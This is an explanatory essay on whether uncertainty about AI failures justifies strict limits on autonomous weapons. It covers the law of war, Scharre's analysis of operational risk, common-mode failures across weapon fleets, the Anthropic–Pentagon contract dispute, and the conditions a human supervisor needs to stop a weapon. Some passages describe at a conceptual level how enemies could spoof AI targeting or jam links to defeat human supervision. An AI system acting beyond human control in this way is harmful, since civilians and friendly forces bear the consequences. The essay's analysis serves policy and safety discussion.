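# Precautionary regulation of autonomous weapons under uncertainty about AI vulnerabilities

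## What the dispute over autonomous weapons and AI failures is about

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, uses sensors and software to select and attack targets without further human action. That person usually also decides where and for how long it operates. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, often to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, and AI systems can fail in ways that their makers did not foresee and that an enemy may provoke on purpose. Governments, soldiers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether this risk calls for new rules. Some want a rule that keeps a human closely involved in every attack, at least until engineers understand the failures better. Others think the existing law of war, which covers all weapons, is enough.

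States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. The wording above follows the US Department of Defense, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same wording. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) describes how these weapons work. The weapon's sensors measure, for example, heat, shape, speed or radio emissions. Its software holds a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to hit, such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle. The weapon strikes when the readings match the profile, so the person who activated it does not know in advance which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where.

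A weapon does not need AI to meet this definition. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves, weapons that lock on to a target a person has picked, and software that only advises a human commander.

People disagree about whether these weapons are already in use partly because the term is so broad. The ICRC paper treats them as already in use, referring to mines and ship defences. But before the UN talks of November 2026, Swissinfo reported that the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that "such weapons" had ever been used, apparently meaning the newer AI-driven kind. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* reports that some 3,000 Russian Veter drones in Ukraine can detect and engage targets autonomously. This claim is about what the drones can do, and outsiders can seldom check whether a person approved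 a given strike.

### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists sort weapons by where the human stands relative to the "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing.

A weapon has a human *in the loop* if a person must approve each attack. The US Congressional Research Service gives the example of "fire and forget" guided missiles, which find their own way to a target that a person has identified. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous, and includes in that category weapons whose operator picks a specific group of targets. Because a person chooses what these weapons hit, they fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

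With a human *on the loop*, the weapon picks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. Scharre (2018), an analyst of military autonomy, gives the example of Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system. More than 30 nations have supervised defensive weapons like this, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2018). Militaries bought these systems for attacks that come too fast for people to respond to, so the supervisor may be least able to intervene in the situations the systems are meant for.

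*Out of the loop* means that no human can intervene once the weapon is active. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it hits its target). The Harpy searches for enemy radars and, according to CNAS, can detonate without human approval.

Militaries currently use autonomous weapons more cautiously than the term might suggest. The ICRC finds that they typically aim these weapons only at objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. But the ICRC also finds that militaries are widening the range of targets and situations and bringing AI into targeting. These changes are much of the reason the dispute is urgent now.

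### Written rules and learned ones

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, among weapons that are decades old, along with Aegis and the Patriot air-defence system. In older autonomous systems like these, engineers wrote the firing conditions themselves. Roughly, the Phalanx fires at an object that has a certain kind of radar return and approaches the ship above a certain speed. An analyst can take such conditions one at a time and ask what else might meet them, such as a friendly aircraft on the wrong heading.

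A mine is the extreme case of rule-based autonomy, since a single condition, such as pressure, sets it off, and anyone can predict what besides a soldier will do so. This predictability did not make mines safe, and most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Rule-based autonomy can therefore do terrible harm, but people could foresee much of that harm.

In machine learning, the conditions come from labelled examples rather than from rules people write. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. Those numbers then determine what the model classifies as a tank, but people cannot simply read the criteria from them. The model might rely on the shape of the turret, or on something that happened to appear with tanks in the training pictures, such as the terrain or the season. Both criteria would work equally well on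 similar pictures, so the difference would show only in new surroundings or when an enemy searched for it.

An AI vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary or an unfamiliar situation can turn into a failure. These weaknesses are hard to list in advance because there is no written set of conditions to work through.

The contrast between rule-based and learned systems is one of degree. Large rule-based programs also surprise their authors, and designers can put a learned component inside written limits, such as a geographic boundary or a shutdown time. War adds problems for both kinds. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, citing hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's.

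### Risk and uncertainty

If an army fires 10,000 shells on a test range and 200 fail to explode, it can estimate the dud rate at about 2 percent and plan around that. This is an example of *risk*, where something may go wrong and people can estimate how likely it is. *Uncertainty*, in the sense economists usually trace to Frank Knight's 1921 work, covers cases where people cannot estimate the likelihood because they lack a relevant record or cannot even list the possible outcomes.

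Testing a learned target recogniser on 10,000 images gives an error rate that holds for similar images. It does not give the probability that an enemy will discover a pattern of paint or netting that hides a truck from the model or makes a bus look like a missile launcher. An enemy who knows how to trigger a mistake may be able to cause it every time, even if it occurs only once in a million ordinary images.

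Policy still tends to be written in terms of risk. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires systems to be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", which is sensible when someone can estimate the probability. The ICRC raises the difficulty of doing so for swarms, groups of weapons that act together. Their users would have to rely on probability distributions tied to the inputs they anticipate, but the problems come from unanticipated inputs. Better testing can turn some uncertainty into risk, though how much is one of the main points in dispute.

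*Autonomy and uncertainty* (2016), a chapter in a book on the law of autonomous weapons, warns against defining them as machines that attack on their own *and* comply with the law while doing so. A lawyer who starts from that definition can only answer that the weapon is lawful if the engineers' claims are true. This leaves out the earlier question of what standards of design, testing and verification the law should demand before anyone believes those claims.

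### The law of war and two meanings of "precaution"

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three duties on attackers. *Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or at soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm one should expect from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack* means taking constant care to spare civilians and doing everything feasible to avoid or at least reduce harm to them.

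Autonomy changes when people have to make these judgments. A soldier who aims a rifle can judge the target in front of them, but in the ICRC's reading, the user of an autonomous weapon must judge every strike it might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active, before activating it. This is manageable for some targets, such as a particular enemy submarine, because a weapon that responds to that submarine's signature is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. But a weapon set to hit the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well hit a similar truck full of fleeing civilians.

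The third duty, to take precautions in attack, applies to the people who plan or decide on a particular attack with a weapon they already have, so it differs from precautionary regulation despite the shared word. These people must verify the target, choose the means and methods that will do least harm to civilians, give a warning where circumstances allow, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC argues that this duty may sometimes oblige a commander to choose a weapon that a human can still stop over one that nobody can, but only if that choice is feasible, meaning practically possible at the time, with military considerations included.

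The *precautionary principle*, which comes from environmental policy, concerns how to regulate technologies whose harms remain unproven. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version, a *precautionary rule*, restricts the technology first and puts the burden of proof on those who want to use it. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper for the UN's disarmament office, Unal and Richard (2024) similarly argue that the high uncertainty about future AI risks calls for precautionary measures, but they do not say how strict the measures should be.

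International humanitarian law (IHL) already requires commanders to take every feasible precaution, but they can do so with a weapon that a precautionary rule would have kept out of the arsenal. The existing requirement therefore does not settle whether states should adopt such a rule.

### What the sides disagree about

The dispute is about whether uncertainty about AI failures justifies strict limits on autonomous weapons before anyone has proved harm. The ICRC believes it does, and wants a treaty that bans weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, bans those that target people, and restricts the rest. The United States opposes a ban and holds that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately, with less danger to civilians. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between them. He says autonomous weapons may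 prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI is "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous ones (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any of the most advanced AI models inside an autonomous weapon.

One disagreement is over what the human must be able to do. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", which must be effective and not merely formal, though they differ on what would count. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and deliberately does not prescribe a single human role. A commander who studies the area, decides to launch and then leaves the weapon to operate alone can meet the US standard.

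Part of the dispute is whether technology-neutral rules, which govern conduct or effects whatever technology an army uses, would work better than rules written specifically for autonomous weapons. The United States and a number of legal scholars argue that existing international humanitarian law (IHL), together with the legal review of each new weapon, can regulate these weapons adequately. The International Committee of the Red Cross agrees that IHL is technology-neutral and already applies to autonomous weapons, but it objects that states disagree about what limits these rules set and that the rules do not address every concern.

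*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria wanted new rules on autonomous weapons, while Russia blocked formal negotiations at the Geneva conference of November 2026, which ended with an agreement to keep talking until 2028. EU diplomats said the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

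### The objection from human dignity

Some arguments against autonomous weapons do not depend on machines failing. Some writers hold that only a moral agent may decide to kill, or that a machine degrades its victims because it cannot recognise them as human. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, grant for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow IHL at least as well as soldiers do. They still object, because IHL permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not oblige them to.

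One example in the dispute comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who took it from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell chose not to shoot a half-dressed enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands. No rule protected the soldier, so a weapon built to attack every lawful target would have fired.

Human feeling can also do harm, since angry or cruel soldiers kill people whom the law protects. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that the freedom to choose is what matters, whatever the motive. That will not satisfy someone who only wants fewer civilian deaths, because the same freedom lets a soldier commit a massacre. But because the objection that machines lack this freedom would apply even to a flawless machine, no test result could weaken it, and it cannot show how much human control the *failures* of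 AI justify.

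## The case for a high bar while AI failures are poorly understood

The argument for restricting autonomous weapons before they have caused a disaster runs roughly like this:

1. An AI weapon can fail in ways that neither its makers nor its users know about.
2. Every copy of the weapon probably has the same flaw.
3. In war, an enemy will search for the flaw and exploit it.
4. Nobody can undo the result, whether that is dead civilians, dead friendly soldiers or a war that began by mistake.
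5. So anyone who wants to remove the human must first show that it is safe to do so.

Four of these are factual claims. The last is a rule for deciding under uncertainty, and someone could accept all four claims and still reject it. Much of the factual case comes from *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for defence professionals. Scharre sets law and morality aside, assumes that the weapon attacks lawfully under most conditions, and examines what happens when it does not.

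### Measuring danger by the damage before correction

People usually judge a machine's safety by how often it fails. Scharre adds a second quantity, *damage potential*, which is the harm a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. It depends on the weapon's explosive power and surroundings, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long a person needs to notice the failure and act. Two weapons with the same error rate can therefore pose very different risks.

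Scharre compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars. Two exist: the HARM, a US missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, and the Harpy. The other two are versions of an imaginary drone that carries several missiles and returns to base. Suppose all four use the same recognition software, and it starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Human role | Time in the air | Wrong targets before a person can stop it |
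|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Pilot chooses the target | About 4.5 minutes | One at most, then the pilot stops firing |
| Harpy | Crew chooses only the area | Over 2.5 hours | One for each Harpy already launched |
| Drone with approval | Controller approves each target | Hours | Probably one at most |
| Drone without approval | Crew chooses only the area | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

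The software is equally bad in every row, but how far the mistake can spread differs. The drone that needs no approval could also start a war. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because the Harpy cannot come back. A drone that can come back might be sent on patrol during a crisis, before any shooting. If it then attacked a real enemy radar, it could start a war even though the radar was a proper military target.

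Scharre always compares an autonomous weapon with the same weapon plus a person, so the comparison does not show that a Harpy is more dangerous than an artillery barrage, which can hit the wrong people without any software. The comparison also depends on the person being able to act in time. Scharre calls a steering wheel "merely the illusion of control" when the driver of a fast self-driving car is inattentive.

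### Why some failures stay unknown

In 2007, all the onboard computers failed on eight American F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. The engineers knew about the date line, but no test had revealed what the software would do there. Scharre also cites figures showing that rigorous testing can reduce ordinary programming errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. Even at those rates, the F-35 fighter, with more than 20 million lines of code, would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors.

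Learned systems also make stranger mistakes. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, image classifiers that were generally about as good as people labelled patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and everyday objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, so the experiment illustrates a kind of mistake but is weak evidence of how common it is today. Scharre also objects to calling such systems simply "unpredictable". They may behave well almost all the time, but nobody can say with confidence under what conditions they will fail.

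Scharre's claim that some failures will always get through rests on *normal accident theory*, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from cases such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its warning light. The reactor shut down but stayed hot, and pressure rose. A relief valve opened to release the pressure but then stuck open, and its indicator also failed.

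All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

Each fault in the chain was ordinary and preventable, but Perrow's point is that nobody can list all the ways such faults can combine. Accidents of this kind require a system that is both *complex*, so that its parts affect one another in ways nobody has mapped, and *tightly coupled*, so that one failure leads to the next before people can respond. In such systems, Perrow argues, serious accidents may be rare but will happen eventually, and no one can reliably calculate the rate beforehand.

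Even a rare error can happen many times over enough encounters. A weapon that wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft in one encounter out of 10,000 would make 200 such attacks in two million encounters, though a buyer might think that error rate safe. A US task force that studied how Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003 put the possible encounters in the millions, so two million is realistic.

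The official estimate of how often a rare error occurs may also be badly wrong. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later.

The claim that accidents are inevitable "over a long enough time horizon" is hard to disprove, and it is also true of airliners, which people board without much worry. Scharre's own study contains a better test of the theory. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict safety programme, and by 2003 it had lost only one more, which the programme had not certified. Good organisation can evidently prevent many accidents, even with machines as complex and dangerous as submarines.

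Scharre replies that few military communities are so disciplined, that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents, and that nobody could impose such standards on every autonomous weapon in every country. This seems right, but it concerns militaries more than the weapons themselves. It is a reason to doubt that most militaries would use autonomous weapons safely, but it does not rule out that a very careful one could.

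Perrow recommended weighing the catastrophe a system could cause against what would be lost by doing without it. He did not conclude that people should abandon every system prone to normal accidents. Scharre applies this reasoning to autonomous weapons and concludes that military necessity "must be quite high" to justify the risk, which is a demanding condition but not a ban.

### A thousand weapons with one flaw

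Software adds a danger that Three Mile Island did not have, because an army may buy thousands of identical copies. Suppose it sends out 1,000 autonomous weapons that each make one decision about a target.

In one fleet of 1,000 weapons, each weapon has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target on a mission, and the errors are independent. The average number of errors per mission is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Most missions will therefore produce between 4 and 16 errors, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million.

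In another fleet, all 1,000 weapons share a single flaw, and on any mission there is a 1 percent chance that conditions trigger it. If they do, every weapon attacks the wrong target. The average is again 10 errors per mission, but 99 missions in 100 produce none and the other produces 1,000, so the standard deviation is about 100.

An analyst who compares only the averages will rate the fleets as equally safe. A commander who judges by experience may wrongly conclude that the fleet with the shared flaw is safer. After 50 missions, the fleet with independent errors will have made about 500 of them, and its problem will be obvious. The fleet with the shared flaw has a 60 percent chance (0.99 to the 50th power) of a perfect record over the same missions.

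Real fleets fall between these extremes. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two weapons' errors, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, equals

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of weapons and p is each one's chance of error. With n = 1,000, p = 0.01 and a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32, ten times what it is for independent errors. A modest overlap between weapons is enough to make large disasters much more likely.

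The degree of overlap depends on the flaw. If fooling the weapon takes an unusual paint scheme, only the copies that encounter it will fail. The F-22s were close to the worst case, since all eight aircraft crossed the same line. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, where one event defeats several safeguards that seemed independent. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over the 30-foot sea wall and knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators.

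Soldiers make mistakes, but Scharre argues that thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same one at once. That is mostly true, though soldiers share orders, maps and intelligence, and a false report can send many units against the wrong target. Correcting shared software is also quicker than retraining an army, because engineers who find a flaw can fix it in every copy. But a thousand weapons may have fired before anyone notices the flaw.

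The usual reason for fearing a 1% chance of a thousand errors more than a certain ten is that harm grows faster than the number of errors. An army can survive ten mistaken strikes in a campaign, terrible as they are for the victims, but a thousand in an hour could destroy its own forces or bring another country into the war. A person who cares only about the expected number of deaths might see no difference between the two risks.

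### An enemy who looks for the flaw

In the example, the failure is triggered by bad luck. The people who run a nuclear plant all want it to work, but an army has opponents whose job is to make its weapons fail. Scharre lists hacking, spoofing and what he calls *behavioural hacking*, exploiting a weapon's predictable reactions without breaking into it, as ways to do this.

An enemy makes the fleet with the shared flaw more dangerous than the other. If independent errors come from random noise, the enemy has little to find, but a shared flaw is worth a long search. If the enemy has a 20 percent chance of discovering the trigger during a war, the expected number of errors from using it once is 200 rather than 10, and the enemy will pick the day when they do the most damage.

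War also makes failures harder to diagnose. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre observes that Soviet leaders had a hotline to Washington, but the United States would hardly have admitted a real attack.

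Scharre's other example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell nearly 10 percent in minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Researchers still disagreed about the cause years later, and US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day. Competing firms do not show each other their programs, so nobody could have tested them together. Opposing armies cannot test their autonomous weapons together for the same reason. Stock exchanges now have automatic "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no one can halt a war in this way.

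Enemies deceive people too, with dummy tanks and false radio messages. The claim has to be that AI systems are more vulnerable than people, because a trick that works on one copy of a system works on all of them, while many soldiers would find a radio order to attack friendly forces absurd. This is plausible for crude tricks, but less so for a careful deception that gives machines and people the same false picture.

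### Turning the danger into a legal duty

In *Autonomy and uncertainty*, the lawyers Nehal Bhuta and Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos separate three kinds of uncertainty. People disagree about what autonomy means, do not know when or how the technology will develop, and cannot be sure how a machine will behave in disorderly, fast-changing surroundings. International environmental law has long dealt with similar problems, since governments often have to decide about a chemical or a dam before anyone knows its full effects. It includes a duty to prevent serious harm to other countries, a duty to assess major projects in advance, and the precautionary principle.

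Bhuta and Pantazopoulos argue that states could already apply principles from this field through Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a legal review of each new weapon. A reviewer would then have to examine how the designers tested and verified the weapon. This approach needs no new treaty, but states carry out these reviews themselves and seldom publish them, so a government that wanted the weapon would be judging its own precautions.

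Precaution does not require a ban. In an interview for *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming, 2025), Bhuta called the technology immature and the risks "vast", and wanted countries to agree on cautious rules for developing and using it. But he thought a ban would be ineffective, because some states would refuse it and the technology might soon develop beyond what the ban's wording covered.

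The ICRC goes further and has proposed since 2021 to ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It argues on legal grounds that weapons with unpredictable effects are likely to strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. The proposal covers a weapon's use as well as its design, so the same weapon could be lawful in the open sea and unlawful in a town.

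In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues object that predictability is a spectrum, with no natural point at which understanding becomes "sufficient". They also think predictability alone should not determine whether a weapon is acceptable, since a highly unpredictable weapon that can do almost no damage might be acceptable. They would instead adapt a method from climate policy that combines the source of danger, the people and things within its reach, how vulnerable these are, and the measures available to limit the harm, and then compares the result with the amount of risk a community will accept.

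This is close to Scharre's view, and it is a fair criticism of a rule based only on predictability. But ranking weapons by likelihood and severity requires some idea of the likelihood, and the precautionary argument is that this is missing. Blanchard and colleagues partly meet this objection by also grading the "background knowledge" behind each estimate, so that a guess does not count the same as a measurement. They concede that it is hard to say which community's tolerance for risk should count. Civilians near the fighting bear much of the danger but usually have no say in what an attacking army considers tolerable.

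### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used a version of this argument against its own customer, the Pentagon. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, directed that AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion.

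Anthropic refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the reasons, using the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Anthropic objected to surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values. It objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because it considered frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, still too unreliable to run them. Amodei accepted that the country might one day need such weapons, but wrote that they required guardrails "which don't exist today". He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

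So Amodei was asking for a temporary and fairly narrow bar. He praised the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, and his claim about frontier models does not cover simpler systems such as the Harpy's radar seeker. But he did not give an error rate or say how reliable a model would have to be before Anthropic dropped its objection, so outsiders cannot tell whether the condition has been met.

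The Pentagon's public reply was largely about who should decide. It wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control" the US military. Apart from the insults, the reply raises a real objection, because an official could agree that today's models are unfit for autonomous weapons and still refuse to let a supplier write military policy into a contract.

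On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had previously reserved for adversaries of the United States. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other systems.

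Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck one down (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

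Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the government in three major cases since 2018. The Washington ruling stands unless the full court reverses it.

The lawsuits concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so they will not settle whether frontier AI is reliable enough to control a weapon. But the dispute shows that a precaution is weak when it exists only in one company's contract. The Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's condition by changing suppliers, and only a rule that bound every supplier, or the Pentagon itself, would have prevented that.

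### A bar for now or for good

Amodei wanted a bar that would end when the technology improved, while some campaigners want a permanent one. The premises of the precautionary argument do not all support the same position.

Ignorance of how AI systems fail is a reason to wait, but it weakens as engineers learn more. It becomes a permanent reason only if one also accepts Perrow's claim that complex systems always have some undiscovered failures. In that case, no developer could ever prove a weapon safe, and a rule that required proof would amount to a permanent ban. People who call their bar temporary should therefore say what evidence would lift it. They could require a limit on the damage a failure could cause instead of proof that nothing will go wrong. Scharre accepts that militaries could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully where there are no civilians, such as under the sea,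 if they tightly limited where and how long the weapons operated.

The danger of shared flaws depends on how armies buy and use weapons. An army that releases 50 weapons at a time and checks the results before sending more cannot lose a thousand to one mistake. It could also run different software in different units, though these systems might still share training data or sensors. The worked example therefore supports limiting how many copies act at once, but it gives little reason to ban a single weapon.

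The risk of deliberate attack is the closest to a permanent reason for caution, because there will always be enemies, and each software update that fixes old weaknesses may introduce new ones for them to find. But this argument depends on machines being easier to fool in large numbers than people are. If that changed, the same argument would favour using machines over people.

Death will always be irreversible, whether an autonomous weapon or a rifle causes it. This explains why the other dangers matter so much, but it does not distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons. It also applies equally to people who die because a slower, human-controlled defence missed an incoming missile.

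Assigning the burden of proof is the hardest step to justify, because each side can claim that the other should carry it. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* proposes dividing the burden by issue, so that opponents of a universal ban carry it on some questions and supporters on others, and concludes that the supporters have not yet met theirs. Under a sensible division, whoever fields a new weapon would have to show that its failures will stay within tolerable limits, and whoever wants a permanent ban would have to show that no future weapon could meet that test. The evidence about complex systems, shared software and hostile opponents strongly supports a high bar today, but a permanent one needs further justification, such as the argument from human dignity.

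Even the temporary version of the argument is incomplete, because the fact that a weapon may fail in unknown ways does not mean that adding a person will help. An army could also respond by using fewer weapons, smaller warheads or no autonomous weapons. Human control is the right remedy only if the person can notice an unfamiliar failure and stop the weapon in time.

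## What a human fail-safe must be able to do

Engineers call a device *fail-safe* if it goes into a safe state when it breaks. Air brakes on a train are an example. Pressure in a pipe that runs the length of the train holds the brakes off. If the pipe bursts or a carriage breaks loose, the pressure falls and the brakes come on, whether or not the driver notices.

A weapon that needs a person's approval for each attack is fail-safe in the strict sense, because it does not attack if the operator faints or the radio fails. A weapon that continues unless a person objects can still attack in either case. People often call the supervisor of such a weapon a fail-safe too, but this is a looser use of the word. The supervisor helps only if they are able to act, and the screen and the link are working, at the moment the weapon goes wrong.

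Requiring an operator to approve an attack does not prevent every failure. The operator may approve an invalid target because the screen labels it as valid, and a software fault may fire the weapon without approval.

It can also be hard to say what the safe state is. A stopped train is usually safe, but a ship's missile defence that switches itself off during an attack leaves the crew exposed, and a missile in flight cannot stop. Scharre makes a similar point about nuclear reactors, which shut down automatically by dropping control rods into the core. At Three Mile Island the reactor shut down, but the accident continued. A person who takes over from a failing machine may also have to keep working before anyone is safe.

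### When the link goes dead

Radio works badly under water, and enemies try to jam it everywhere else. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when it loses contact with its operator. Scharre describes three options for uncrewed vehicles:

- *Fail-safe*: the vehicle attacks only targets that a person approved earlier, and protects itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming.
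- *Fail-dangerous*: it still attacks only approved targets, but may use limited lethal force to defend itself.
- *Fail-deadly*: it may also attack new targets that nobody has approved.

If a supervised weapon fails deadly, meaning that it keeps attacking when it loses contact with its operator, an enemy can end human supervision by jamming the radio link. An enemy who had found a way to turn the weapon against its own side would want to jam the link first, so that nobody could intervene.

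Even the option that Scharre calls fail-safe is safe only for some targets. A radar station that a commander approved at noon is probably still a radar station at one o'clock, but a soldier may have surrendered or been wounded by then. The only safe setting against people is for the weapon to hold its attack until the link returns.

Scharre accepts that a fail-deadly design may sometimes leave friendly forces at less risk overall. A military might also deliberately cut the communications link so that hackers cannot use it, but he thinks this would be a strange choice. Malicious software can still get in during maintenance, and without a link nobody could regain control of the weapon.

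A supervisor's distance from the weapon affects whether they can stop it. The supervised defensive weapons in use today mostly sit on the ships, bases and vehicles they protect, with their crews close by. Commands travel through cables, and if those commands fail, someone can physically disable the weapon. A supervisor far away has only software and a radio link, and a cyberattack that makes the weapon misfire could also lock the supervisor out.

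### What the person needs

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause large-scale disasters, says that people can intervene only if they have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity. A person supervising a weapon must also understand it and have the authority to refuse.

| The person needs | A sign that it is missing |
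|---|---|
| Information that does not depend on the weapon's own sensors | The screen shows the weapon's label for the target and little else |
| Time | The weapon can attack again before anyone could react to its last attack |
| Understanding of the system | Operators cannot say where the weapon works badly, and its behaviour often surprises them |
| Authority to refuse | People who stop an attack have to justify themselves, and people who allow one do not |
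| A means of stopping that survives the failure | The stop command runs through the same software or radio link that may have failed |

An American air crew over Serbia on 17 April 1999 had most of what a human fail-safe needs. In an account that Scharre quotes, two F-15E jets set out to destroy a mobile radar. One launched a missile, which an officer in the jet steered by watching video from the missile's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording showed an unmistakable Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

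The crew did not know why there was a church where the radar should have been, but they did not need to know why to see that the target was wrong. This is encouraging for the supervision of AI weapons, which may fail for reasons nobody has thought of. A supervisor who cannot learn every way a weapon might go wrong can still learn what a proper target looks like.

The officer could object only because the missile sent back a picture. A symbol and the word "radar" would have given the officer no grounds to object. The picture came from the weapon's own camera, so it was not a fully independent check, but it was good enough because the mistake lay in the coordinates, which came from elsewhere. If the enemy had fooled the camera itself, the crew would have needed a second aircraft or an observer on the ground to catch the mistake.

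In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) draw the same distinction between seeing a target in its surroundings and seeing an abstract mark on a radar screen. They argue that if the operator only rubber-stamps the machine's calculations, a supposedly remote-controlled weapon may in effect be autonomous.

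They expect users to be able to predict what a weapon will do where it is used, and what the consequences will be, but not to know its inner workings. When a complex system fails, however, people without deeper knowledge may be unable to work out what it is doing. This problem has contributed to several airliner crashes, and machine learning makes it worse.

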